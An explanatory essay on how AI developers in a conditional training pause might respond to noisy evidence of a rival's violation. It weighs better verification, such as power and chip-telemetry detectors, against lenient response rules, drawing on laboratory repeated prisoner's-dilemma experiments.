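# Better verification or lenient norms: how to respond to noisy evidence that a rival AI developer is breaking a pause

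## AI pauses, noisy evidence and the two possible responses

In an AI pause, a developer temporarily stops or limits a specified kind of AI training or deployment. A developer that pauses while its competitors continue loses ground to them, so a pause between rivals will usually be conditional, meaning that each developer pauses only while the others do. Each developer therefore needs good evidence that the others are pausing, and that evidence will sometimes be wrong.

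Two developers, A and B, have agreed to stop training models above a certain size. Four months into the pause, an outside monitor reports to A that the power draw at one of B's data centres looks like that of a large training run. B denies it. If B has resumed training, A's competitive position weakens every week it waits. If the report is wrong and A resumes anyway, A has broken a pause that B was keeping, and B will soon receive an accurate report that A is training again.

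A can prepare for this moment in two ways. One is verification, which means getting clearer evidence through more sensors, more inspections or outside evaluators who have employee-like access to B. The other is leniency, which means adopting a rule that A stays paused after the first bad report and acts only if more follow. A developer can combine them, though each has drawbacks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that any agreement with China on the pace of AI must either have "ironclad verifiability" or, as The Indian Express reported, be limited enough that defection would not be militarily existential. With the stakes limited in that way, a developer could also accept the risk of overlooking a bad report.

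### How a report can be wrong

Noise is anything that makes the evidence about a rival differ from what the rival chose to do. It can enter at two points, each with a different remedy.

Suppose B's managers order every large run to stop, but one continues. Perhaps a team never received the instruction, or an automatic scheduler restarted the job. This is an execution error, because B meant to comply but did not. The monitor's report is accurate, and A goes wrong only if it infers that B intended to cheat. The reverse also happens, for example when a developer starts a run intending to cheat and the run crashes. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) uses "noise" in this sense, to mean a small probability that a player's action will be the opposite of the one intended.

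In an observation error, by contrast, B has kept its promise but the monitor reports that it hasn't. Large training runs tend to repeat a cycle of about a second. The chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, so the electricity draw of the whole facility rises and falls in step. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for that rhythm and tested it on simulated power data. They state explicitly that a detection shows only that the chips are following a periodic schedule, which does not establish that they are training a model. Bulk inference, in which a developer runs a finished model over a large batch of inputs, can have a similar rhythm, and so can the power-management loop of a single chip. A developer that stopped training and used its idle chips to evaluate its existing models, which a pause should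 allow, might therefore trigger the alarm.

The party doing the monitoring can also cause the error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the current flowing into a chip with earlier recordings of permitted work. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. Inspectors could produce this result in good faith by recording too little. Because this kind of error repeats, a second report would also be false, and a rule that requires one before responding would only delay the mistake.

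A better meter can reduce observation errors but not execution errors, because in an execution error the run it detects really happened. To handle execution errors, A needs either evidence about what B intended or a response that allows for accidents.

### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm is a report of a violation when the rival complied. A missed violation is a report of compliance when the rival cheated. (A report of a run that B tried and failed to stop is not a false alarm, since B did train.)

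Both arise because someone has to classify what chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one way to show that a data centre is not hosting a large training run, by classifying enough of its chip-hours as something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that could do part of this work. It reads nine physical measurements from a chip once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, and estimates the probability that each short stretch of activity is training. The operator must then choose a threshold above which a stretch counts as training. In their baseline test, the classifier caught 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

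The table below shows what happens when the operator changes only the threshold. Only the row with Rahman and Tajdari's rates comes from measurement. The other rows are illustrative calculations that assume the scores for permitted work and for training follow two bell curves of equal width, as far apart as the measured rates imply.

| Evidence required before a report of training | False alarms per 1,000 stretches of permitted work | Missed violations per 1,000 stretches of training |
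|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 2 |
| As in Rahman and Tajdari's test | 31 | 11 |
| Strong | 10 | 33 |
| Very strong | 1 | 142 |

B's conduct is the same in every row. A stricter standard of proof makes A less likely to accuse B falsely but more likely to miss a real violation. Which row is best depends on how much harm each mistake does. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept extra false alarms, and a company that rents out chips to raise the threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Rivals in a pause have both worries, since a false alarm can end a pause that was working and a missed violation can give the other side a lead. To reduce both kinds of error at once, A needs evidence that better distinguishes training from other work, which is the main thing that spending on verification can provide.

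Patience can also help when errors come and go at random. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive five-second windows look suspicious. This brief leniency filters out random errors, but it doesn't correct for the incomplete recording described above.

### The game behind the problem

Economists and biologists study this kind of situation with the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate, which here means keeping the pause, or to defect, which means training. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, used the payoffs below in one version of its laboratory experiment. Each cell lists A's points first.

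| | B cooperates (pauses) | B defects (trains) |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (pauses)** | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| **A defects (trains)** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating takes 2 points from a player and gives the partner 8, so the benefit-cost ratio is 4. A earns 2 points more by defecting, whatever B does (8 instead of 6 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 if B defects), and the same holds for B. Two players who meet once and care only about their own points will therefore both defect and earn nothing, although they would have earned 6 each if both had cooperated.

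Repetition can make defection unprofitable. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, there is a fixed chance after each round, called the continuation probability, that the same two players will play another. Fudenberg and colleagues set it at 7/8, so a game lasts eight rounds on average and the players cannot tell which round is the last. Suppose B answers any defection by defecting once in the next round. A gains 2 points by defecting now. If there is a next round, A then loses 8 points by cooperating while B punishes it, after which both can return to cooperation. The expected loss is 7/8 × 8 = 7 points, so the defection does not pay. With these payoffs, the same is true at any continuation probability above one quarter. For AI developers, the analogous quantity is the chance that the two will still be facing each other, with something left to lose, when the next report arrives. A developer that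 expects one more training run to settle the race has little reason to fear retaliation.

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last observed move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after it has observed the partner defect twice in a row.

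### What one error does to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat has a weakness when moves can go wrong. In the example below, A and B both play tit-for-tat, and B defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 6, 6 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Defect (by accident) | −2, 8 |
| 3 | Defect, copying round 2 | Cooperate, copying round 2 | 8, −2 |
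| 4 | Cooperate, copying round 3 | Defect, copying round 3 | −2, 8 |
| 5 | Defect, copying round 4 | Cooperate, copying round 4 | 8, −2 |

From round 2 onwards the players take turns punishing each other. Each averages 3 points a round instead of 6, though neither decided to end the cooperation. Only another error can break the pattern, and it may make matters worse. If B means to retaliate in round 4 but cooperates by mistake, both players return to cooperation. If instead A means to cooperate in that round but defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another error. In a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table, so each again averages 3 points a round. Rarer errors make both the good and the bad spells longer but don't change this average, provided that some errors occur.

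An observation error starts the same cycle but is harder to repair. Suppose B cooperates in round 2, but A receives a report of defection. A retaliates in round 3, which B sees as an unprovoked attack. After an execution error, B may at least know that it slipped. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer told players when it had reversed their own move, but never when it had reversed their partner's. A player who knows that its own move was reversed can accept one round of punishment without hitting back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) lists such contrition among the known ways of coping with errors, alongside generosity, which means leaving some defections unanswered. But contrition doesn't help after a false alarm, because B doesn't know that it has anything to be contrite about.

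If A plays tit-for-two-tats instead, the cycle never begins. A loses 8 points to the accidental defection in round 2 but doesn't retaliate, and both players cooperate from round 3 onwards. However, a less honest partner can exploit this patience. Suppose that B deliberately defects in every other round. It never defects twice in a row, so A never retaliates. B averages 7 points a round, one more than it would earn by always cooperating, and A averages 2. Against tit-for-tat, the same alternation would earn B only 3. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for this alternating strategy in their data because it exploits tit-for-two-tats. A developer that announced it would ignore any single bad report could invite the same behaviour, especially if each violation had time to produce something useful before the next report was due.

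### Leniency and forgiveness

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tolerance. They call a strategy lenient if it does not retaliate for the first defection, and forgiving if it tries to return to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient, because it punishes at once and stops as soon as the partner cooperates. Grim is neither, because it defects for the rest of the game after the first defection by either player. A modified Grim that waits for two consecutive rounds containing a defection before defecting permanently is lenient but not forgiving. Tit-for-two-tats is both lenient and forgiving.

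In a pause, a lenient developer does not resume training after a first bad report about its rival, though it may ask for an explanation. A forgiving developer may resume training in retaliation, but it stops again once the evidence indicates that its rival has stopped. The difference may matter more for AI developers than for players in a laboratory game, because a model trained during a period of retaliation still exists after both sides return to the pause.

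No AI pause has yet produced the data needed to judge these rules. The halts of 2026, such as OpenAI's suspension of training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks (reported in The Indian Express), did not involve the same parties responding to each other over many rounds under known error rates. Laboratory games do provide such data. The experimenter sets the error rate, can vary it while holding the payoffs constant, and sees both the move each player intended and the move that took effect. Errors also make the players' rules easier to identify, because two people who cooperate in every round never reveal how they would respond to a defection.

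## An experiment that varied noise and measured leniency

The experiment that supplied the payoffs above also bears directly on the choice between clearer evidence and more patience. Fudenberg and colleagues varied how often moves went wrong and recorded how people responded to those errors. They recruited 384 people and ran 18 sessions at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. In 90 minutes, each person played about ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer, each with a different anonymous partner. Players also never met anyone whom an earlier partner could have influenced, so they had no reputation to build or protect.

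In every group, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. The computer flipped each intended move to its opposite at an error rate that the players knew, which was 1/8, 1/16 or zero depending on the group. At the 1/8 rate, games averaged eight rounds and contained, on average, one flipped move by each player. Cooperating always cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, for benefit-cost ratios of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4 in different groups. The stakes were small. Thirty points were worth a dollar, and the average subject went home with $22, including a $10 show-up fee.

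With an error rate of 1/8 and a ratio of 1.5, the only equilibrium for self-interested players (a pair of strategies from which neither can gain by changing strategy alone) is for both to defect in every round. At the three higher ratios, cooperative equilibria also exist. Fudenberg and colleagues tested all four ratios at an error rate of 1/8 but lowered the error rate only at a ratio of 4. Their evidence on the effect of reducing noise therefore comes entirely from the ratio most favourable to cooperation.

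### How they measured leniency and identified strategies

To measure leniency, Fudenberg and colleagues took every case in which both players had cooperated until one of them defected, and counted how often the other player still cooperated in the next round. To measure forgiveness, they took players who had begun by cooperating, met a defection and then defected themselves, and calculated the share who went back to cooperating in the following round. Both measures, like most of the results below, use only the last four games of each session, when subjects had some experience.

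A single decision does not reveal a whole strategy, so they also estimated what share of subjects used each of 20 strategies. The method assumes every subject follows one strategy throughout but sometimes slips when choosing a move. These slips are separate from the computer's flips. Suppose a partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2, and the subject cooperates in round 3. Tit-for-tat calls for defection in round 3, so a tit-for-tat player must have slipped, whereas a tit-for-two-tats player has followed the rule. The estimated probability of a slip is 1/(1 + e^(1/γ)), where γ is fitted to the data. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, γ was 0.43, which implies slips in about 9% of choices. A tit-for-two-tats player is therefore about ten times as likely as a tit-for-tat player to cooperate in round 3. Multiplying such probabilities over all of a subject's choices gives the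 likelihood of those choices under each strategy, and the final estimate is the mix of strategies that makes the whole group's choices most likely.

When Fudenberg and colleagues tried this method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, it recovered roughly the right share for each strategy, though it could miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players used. The method also cannot find a strategy that is not on the list, which matters for the results on exploitation.

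At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, an estimated 23% of players always defected, 20% played tit-for-two-tats and only 7% played tit-for-tat. Most of the rest used other lenient strategies, such as waiting for three defections in a row before retaliating. In the questionnaires that Fudenberg and colleagues reproduce in their web appendix, many subjects describe giving a partner the benefit of the doubt. One wrote, "I punished for multiple B choices, not when it was just one" (B was the neutral label for defecting).

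Subjects seem to have been patient for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. At the end of each session they could share money with a stranger, and those who gave more were no more lenient in the game. This makes the experiment more relevant to AI developers, who may have little goodwill towards their competitors but could still be lenient for strategic reasons.

### What less noise bought

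The table below gives the results at a ratio of 4, where only the error rate changed.

| | Error rate 1/8 | Error rate 1/16 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 59% | 82% | 78% |
| Cooperation in the first round | 76% | 87% | 83% |
| Leniency | 66% | 77% | 42% |
| Forgiveness | 32% | 47% | 19% |
| Estimated share of constant defectors | 23% | 5% | 7% |

Halving the error rate to 1/16 raised cooperation from 59% to 82%, and the average player scored roughly 1.3 more points a round, out of a possible 6. Removing the remaining errors did not measurably help. Cooperation was slightly lower with no errors than at 1/16, but the difference was well within chance. With only 58 subjects in one group and 48 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

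The fall in leniency may explain why cooperation stopped rising. When the computer flipped no moves, a defection could only be deliberate, and most players answered it with one of their own. Eliminating errors therefore prevented retaliation for accidents but also made players less tolerant of the defections that remained. Between the two noisy versions, players were somewhat more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, though the difference was only marginally significant. One might expect the most leniency when accidents are most common, and Fudenberg and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

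People changed their strategies as the noise changed, so these results mix the effect of fewer errors with the effect of different behaviour. The equilibrium calculations in the web appendix separate the two by giving the points two players can expect from a whole game at a ratio of 4 if both use the same strategy. Lenient Grim is the modified Grim that waits for two consecutive bad rounds.

| Strategy used by both players | Error rate 1/8 | Error rate 1/16 | No errors |
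|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 19.6 | 25.7 | 48 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30.6 | 35.2 | 48 |
| Lenient Grim | 34.1 | 41.9 | 48 |

With no errors, the three strategies earn the same because neither player ever has anything to punish. At an error rate of 1/8, two Grim players would gain about 6 points by halving the error rate and more than 14 by adopting the lenient version. Doing both would gain 22, more than the two gains added together. Halving the error rate cuts the chance that a round contains a flipped move from 23% to 12%. Cooperation between lenient players ends after two such rounds in a row, and the chance of that falls from 5.5% to 1.5%. For two parties that both mean to comply, patience and accuracy are therefore partly complements, since money spent on reducing noise achieves more when neither side reacts to the first bad signal.

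Less noise might matter even more where cooperation is worth less, though the experiment cannot confirm this. In the web appendix, at a ratio of 1.5 and an error rate of 1/8, a constant defector earns slightly more against a tit-for-tat partner than another tit-for-tat player does (5.23 points versus 5.09). At an error rate of 1/16, the tit-for-tat player earns more (5.87 versus 4.27). A developer that gains only a little from its rival's pause might therefore have more reason to pay for lower noise than the results at a ratio of 4 suggest.

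At least one result from this experiment has held up in an independent test. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory studies from two leading journals, using samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven replications succeeded, including that of the study by Fudenberg and colleagues, although effects across all 18 averaged 66% of their original size. They tested only one comparison between treatments from each paper, so the replication does not confirm the estimated strategies or every figure above. Anna Dreber is an author of both papers.

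### What leniency earned

To find out which strategies did well, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each one against the mix their subjects had used. The table gives the expected points per game at an error rate of 1/8. These are simulated payoffs, not the subjects' own earnings. The last two rows show strategies that almost no one played.

| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
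|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Lenient Grim (two bad rounds) | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Defect first, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |
| Defect first, then Grim after three bad rounds | 2.34 | 9.54 | 14.83 | 28.92 |

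At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats earned more than any other strategy that people used, and constant defection earned 29% less. Subjects whose play best fitted constant defection also took home 0.91 points a round less than everyone else at this ratio.

Most of that advantage came from being willing to cooperate at all, and little came from leniency. Tit-for-tat earned only 2% less than the more lenient tit-for-two-tats. One reason is that a tit-for-tat player who punishes an accident often faces someone who overlooks the punishment, so no feud begins. A pause between two developers may involve only one pairing, and if both play tit-for-tat, neither will overlook the other's punishment. Grim did much worse than both strategies because a single accident ended cooperation for the rest of the game.

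At a ratio of 1.5 the lenient strategies did badly. Constant defection earned the most, at 3.73 points, and among the cooperative strategies the less patient ones earned more. Grim earned 3.02, tit-for-tat 2.40, tit-for-two-tats 1.53 and a version that waits for three defections 0.90. Leniency did worse at this ratio partly because successful cooperation brings only 1 point a round, compared with 6 at a ratio of 4. A player who keeps cooperating with a defector loses 2 points a round at either ratio, so restoring cooperation makes up for much less of the loss at 1.5. Strategies that start by defecting and never cooperate first were also more common at the lower ratio, with an estimated share of 43%, compared with 23% at a ratio of 4.

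People adjusted to this, showing leniency in 63% to 67% of the relevant cases at the three higher ratios and much less often at 1.5. The exact figure at 1.5 is unclear, because Fudenberg and colleagues give 17% in the text of their manuscript but 29% in its summary table and the web appendix.

At a ratio of 2, the most profitable strategy in use was lenient Grim, which delays punishment but never forgives. Subjects behaved similarly. They were about as lenient as at a ratio of 4 but forgave only 18% of the time, compared with 32%. This suggests that when the gains from cooperation are moderate, it may be worth waiting for a second signal but not trying to rebuild the arrangement afterwards.

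Before copying the lenient players, a developer would therefore need to estimate its own ratio of what it gains from its rival's pause to what it loses by pausing. The ratio is high if the developer thinks unrestrained training by others is dangerous to everyone, including itself. If it mainly wants to protect its market share and regards the danger as remote, the ratio may be close to 1, and the experiment gives it little reason to be lenient.

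Even at a ratio of 4, 16% of subjects defected in more than 85% of their rounds and did not learn from their losses. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these people expected everyone else to defect, so they rarely tried cooperating and had little chance to discover their mistake. Noise made it even harder to discover, because a partner's occasional cooperation could always have been an accident. A developer that assumes its competitors will cheat could get stuck in the same way.

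### How a partner can exploit leniency

Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium at any of the four ratios. Even with noise, a player who defects every other round does better against it than another tit-for-two-tats player would. Noise limits this advantage because some of that player's cooperative moves come out as defections, which gives the partner two defections in a row to punish.

The experiment's rules imply that, at a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, an alternator can expect about 44 points against a tit-for-two-tats player, about 3 more than it would get by honestly playing tit-for-two-tats itself. Its partner can then expect about 17 points instead of 41, or 24 fewer. A developer deciding how patient to be should keep that larger number in mind, since it can lose a lot even when a rival gains little by cheating.

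Reducing the error rate makes this cheating more attractive if the victim's rule stays the same. At an error rate of 1/16, the alternator's advantage over an honest player grows from about 3 points to about 5, because accidents expose it less often. A tolerance that suits a noisy environment can be too generous for a quieter one, so two developers that reduce accidents should reconsider how many unexplained violations they will overlook.

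Lenient Grim is a lenient strategy without this weakness. At a ratio of 4, it is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, so a player whose partner uses it cannot gain by switching to alternation or any other strategy. It would not be an equilibrium without noise, because a player could defect once in the first round, knowing that the partner would overlook it and that no accident would follow. With noise, a single accident after a deliberate defection can end cooperation permanently. Accidents sometimes end cooperation between honest players too, which is why two lenient Grim players can expect only 34 points, while two tit-for-two-tats players can expect 41.

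A subtler kind of exploitation is to defect only in the first round and then play a lenient strategy. The defection brings an immediate gain, and a lenient partner does not retaliate. Against the strategies that subjects actually used, the best strategy of this kind would have earned more than any they played at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. The best cooperative strategy would have earned 5.3%, 0.9% and 0.2% less, respectively. Yet when Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the shares of all 20 strategies at these ratios, neither the alternator nor any strategy that defected first and then turned lenient exceeded 1%. They suggest that such play did not fit people's intuitions about cooperation, and that its advantage was too small to discover by trial and error.

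In the questionnaires, however, at least six subjects described defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. One, at a ratio of 2, usually cooperated but would "slip in a few B's" that might look accidental. Another, at an error rate of 1/16, defected about every fourth time, then returned to cooperating so that the partner would blame chance. The list of 20 strategies included no rule for occasional, disguised defection, so the estimation would probably have classified these subjects as cooperators who slipped. Exploitation may therefore have been more common than the tiny shares for the listed exploitative strategies suggest.

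A deliberate defection is easier to pass off as an error when it follows a record of cooperation. Suppose, to simplify, that 77% of players intend to cooperate every time and 23% intend to defect every time, with an error rate of 1/8. If a stranger defects on the first move, the chance that the stranger is a cooperator whose move was an error is only about one in three. If the same defection follows three cooperative moves, the chance is above 99%. Some subjects reasoned this way when they gave the benefit of the doubt. But the inference is sound only if nobody cooperates to earn trust and then cheats, and one subject wrote of cooperating first to establish a pattern, so that later defections would look like errors.

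A well-resourced rival would probably find these strategies. The subjects took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision and stood to gain a few cents by cheating. An AI developer could spend weeks on the question and simulate its competitor's response rule, much as Fudenberg and colleagues did to produce their payoffs. A subject who considered alternating could not tell whether the next partner was patient or would stop cooperating for good. That uncertainty deterred cheating somewhat, but a competitor that publishes its response rule removes it.

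But a profitable deception is easier to find than to carry out. In the laboratory, a deliberate defection could pass for a computer error, and no one could investigate. A developer that resumes training leaves job logs and electricity bills, and its employees know what they were told to run. It also has to explain each incident, and the explanations become less believable as they accumulate. A rule that counts violations over a longer period would use this to catch a rival that never offends twice in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for subjects who stopped cooperating once a partner's share of defections passed some threshold, and found no significant number of them. The subjects' leniency was therefore fairly exploitable, and it was profitable partly because few partners exploited it systematically.

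### The noise was in the moves, not in the reports

The main limit on applying these results to a pause is that the subjects always knew what their partners had done and were unsure only whether their partners had meant to do it. All of the noise was therefore execution error, with no false alarms or missed violations.

Halving the error rate halved the number of accidents, but subjects saw their partners' moves accurately throughout. The rise from 59% to 82% cooperation is therefore evidence for preventing mistakes, and it supports better outside monitoring only by analogy. The equivalent in a pause would be for B to gain tighter control of its own systems, so that fewer training jobs restart against its managers' orders. Subjects didn't know whether their partners had intended a move, which is the kind of information an inspector would provide by establishing whether B had meant to restart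 a job. A follow-up experiment tested the effect of this information by showing players their partners' intentions.

The losses from leniency would differ too. When a subject overlooked an accidental defection at a ratio of 4, the subject still lost the 8 points that the partner had failed to provide. A developer that overlooks a false alarm has no such loss, because its rival never trained. In that respect, leniency should do less harm in a pause with unreliable monitors than it did in the laboratory. But missed violations could make it do more harm. A developer that waits for a second bad report may have put up with several violations by then, because its monitor misses some, whereas tit-for-two-tats players in the experiment could be sure that they had overlooked exactly one defection.

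## Experiments that changed how accurately partners could be observed

In an AI pause the monitor can be wrong, so a developer may not know what its rival did, let alone why. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recreated this uncertainty in a laboratory with 240 students at Ohio State University. During a game, the students never saw a partner's move. After each round, they had to judge what the other player had done from a noisy number shown to both. Economists call this kind of shared signal public monitoring.

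The number averaged 20 if both players had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had. The computer added a random error, up or down, whose average size was 0, 1, 4 or 10 points, depending on the group. A fifth group saw no number, which is equivalent to infinite noise. In these five groups, each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. A sixth group saw their partners' moves perfectly but changed partners after every round, so each game lasted one round.

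When both players cooperated in a round, each earned 25 points, and when both defected, each earned 16. When only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. The points depended only on the true moves, and players did not learn their points until the game ended. As in a pause, a false alarm therefore did no harm unless somebody reacted to it.

Even an average error of 1 point made the number hard to interpret. Suppose a player has cooperated and treats anything below 19 as a sign that the partner defected. With an average error of 1 point, this player misjudges the partner 18% of the time. The rate rises to 39% with an average error of 4 points and 45% with 10, which is hardly better than guessing.

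### Lowering the cut-off as a form of leniency

A simple way to use such a number is a threshold strategy, which cooperates if the last number was above a cut-off and otherwise defects. Lowering the cut-off makes the strategy more lenient, because only a worse number then triggers defection. The table below, calculated from the experiment's rules, shows the effect for a player who has cooperated. In the table, a missed violation means that the partner alone defects and the number stays above the cut-off.

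| Cut-off | False alarms (noise 1) | Missed violations (noise 1) | False alarms (noise 4) | Missed violations (noise 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.8% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.9% | 93% | 18% | 70% |
| 14 | 0.1% | 99% | 11% | 82% |

The operator of a training detector faces the same trade-off when choosing how much evidence to require before reporting a violation. A developer should therefore find out how much evidence its monitor requires before deciding to wait for a second report. If the monitor reports only near-certain violations, the system is already somewhat lenient, and waiting makes it more so.

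Players can sustain cooperation while missing most violations if the punishment is severe enough. Aoyagi and Fréchette calculated the most that two self-interested players could earn in an equilibrium where both follow the same rule, and showed that a version of Grim achieves this maximum. Players using it cooperate until the number falls below a cut-off, then defect for the rest of the game. At a noise level of 1, the best cut-off is about 15.6. A lone defection triggers punishment less than 5% of the time, but losing all future cooperation is bad enough to deter it. False alarms occur in 0.6% of rounds, so honest players keep 95% of the possible gains.

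At a noise level of 4, the best cut-off falls to about 14.2, but false alarms still rise to 12% of rounds. Cooperation between two honest players then collapses after eight or nine rounds on average, if the game lasts that long, and they keep only 49% of the gains.

At a noise level of 10, no cut-off deters cheating. While cooperation lasts, a player who cheats in every round earns 12 points more per round than under mutual defection, and an honest player earns 9 more. Cheating therefore earns more overall unless it raises the chance that cooperation ends in a given round by at least a third. But at this noise level, even the numbers that most strongly suggest cheating are only 1.22 times as likely after a lone defection as after mutual cooperation, so cheating raises that chance by at most 22%. A harsher response can't fix this because the punishment is already permanent. By Aoyagi and Fréchette's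 formulas, self-interested players can sustain cooperation only up to a noise level of about 5.5.

### What the players earned

In the next table, 0% means players earned as much as two constant defectors would, and 100% means they earned as much as two constant cooperators would. The results exclude the first games of each session, when players were still learning.

| Noise level | Best possible in equilibrium | What players earned |
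|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 46.7% |
| Infinite (no number) | 0% | 27.0% |
| One-shot game, moves seen perfectly | 0% | 41.8% |

Each increase in noise lowered payoffs by a statistically significant amount. Players did worse than the theoretical maximum when noise was low and better when it was high. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that mistakes could explain both results. At low noise, the best rule is to cooperate nearly always, so most mistakes are defections, which provoke punishment. The best rule at high noise is to defect, so most mistakes are cooperative moves, which raise the total payoff. Mistakes, rather than goodwill, may therefore explain some of the extra payoff at high noise.

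At a noise level of 10, players did not do significantly better than in the one-shot game. They faced the same partner for ten rounds on average, but the signal was too poor for repetition to help. A developer also can't rely on the 42% cooperation seen in one-shot games, because Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that favour cooperation. They cite an earlier one-shot experiment with less favourable payoffs in which cooperation fell to around 5%.

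Players in all groups earned almost the same in their first game. By the third game, cooperation was rising in groups with a noise level of 4 or less and falling in the others. In the last game, 85% of players in the three less noisy groups opened by cooperating, compared with 41% in the other three. The goodwill that started cooperation did not sustain it once people had seen how the game worked.

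This is a reason to distrust early success in a badly monitored pause. Two developers might keep their promises for the first few months and conclude that their monitoring was good enough, before either had learned how little it could detect. Developers may not learn at the same speed as the students, who learned from a series of partners, because each developer would be learning about only one.

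Players became more lenient as the signals got noisier. Aoyagi and Fréchette estimated threshold strategies from the players' choices and found that, in most groups, a single cut-off applied to the latest number described play as well as more elaborate versions did. For a player who always opened by cooperating, their estimates imply a cut-off of about 16.6 with no noise, 15.4 at a noise level of 1, and 9.4 at a noise level of 4, where a slightly more complex version fitted better. Players followed these cut-offs loosely. Even cut-offs fitted to each player individually matched an average of 88% of choices with no noise and 77% at a noise level of 4.

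At a noise level of 4, a cut-off of 9.4 misses about 94% of lone defections, so a selfish partner could have cheated with little risk of punishment. Aoyagi and Fréchette calculate that two players using the single cut-off rule are in equilibrium only up to a noise level of about 3.4. Players at noise level 4 earned more than the best equilibrium allows, partly because they tolerated bad numbers and their partners did not fully exploit that tolerance.

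### The same game with perfect, public and private reports

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept the expected payoffs the same and changed only what players could observe. The figures here come from this working paper; a journal published a revised version in 2019. They recruited 206 people at New York University. Cooperating cost a player 8 points and gave the partner about 30, a benefit-cost ratio of 3.8, and each game again had a 90% chance of continuing after every round.

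One group saw their partners' moves perfectly. In the other two groups, the computer reported each move and was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both reports under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the report about the other. So only public monitoring let a wrongly accused player see why their partner was retaliating.

Unlike in the 2009 experiment, players' points depended on the reports. A cooperator whose partner had also cooperated received 46 points after a correct report but 8 after a false alarm. In this respect the errors resembled the accidental defections in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the group with perfect monitoring the same random variation in points.

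The results below come from the last four games, except for the third row, which covers more of the session.

| | Perfect | Public, 10% errors | Private, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after one's own cooperation and a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
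| Estimated share who always cooperated | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Estimated share who always defected | 31% | 19% | 27% |

Adding noise did not reduce cooperation. With public reports, players cooperated significantly more than with perfect monitoring. With private reports they cooperated just as much, although in theory cooperation should be very difficult when neither player knows what the other has seen. Cooperation did not differ significantly between public and private reports, so the experiment does not show that rivals should share everything their monitors find.

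Noise changed how people responded to bad reports. With perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat (18%) and Grim (12%), which both retaliate at once. With noisy public reports, almost nobody used either. The most common cooperative strategy was to always cooperate (20%), followed by waiting for two bad reports in a row and then punishing for at least two rounds (16%).

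With private reports, about 20% of players kept a running score. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good report and falls by 1 after a bad one, but never goes above 2 or below −2. The player cooperates as long as the score is at least 0. Partners therefore earn tolerance through good reports. A bad report in the first round triggers immediate retaliation, but after two good reports it takes three bad ones in a row. A similar rule might suit a pause if the developer using it made each violation count for more than each clean report. When they count equally, a partner that cooperates first and then defects every other round never faces retaliation if the reports are accurate.

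### How patience makes up for bad reports

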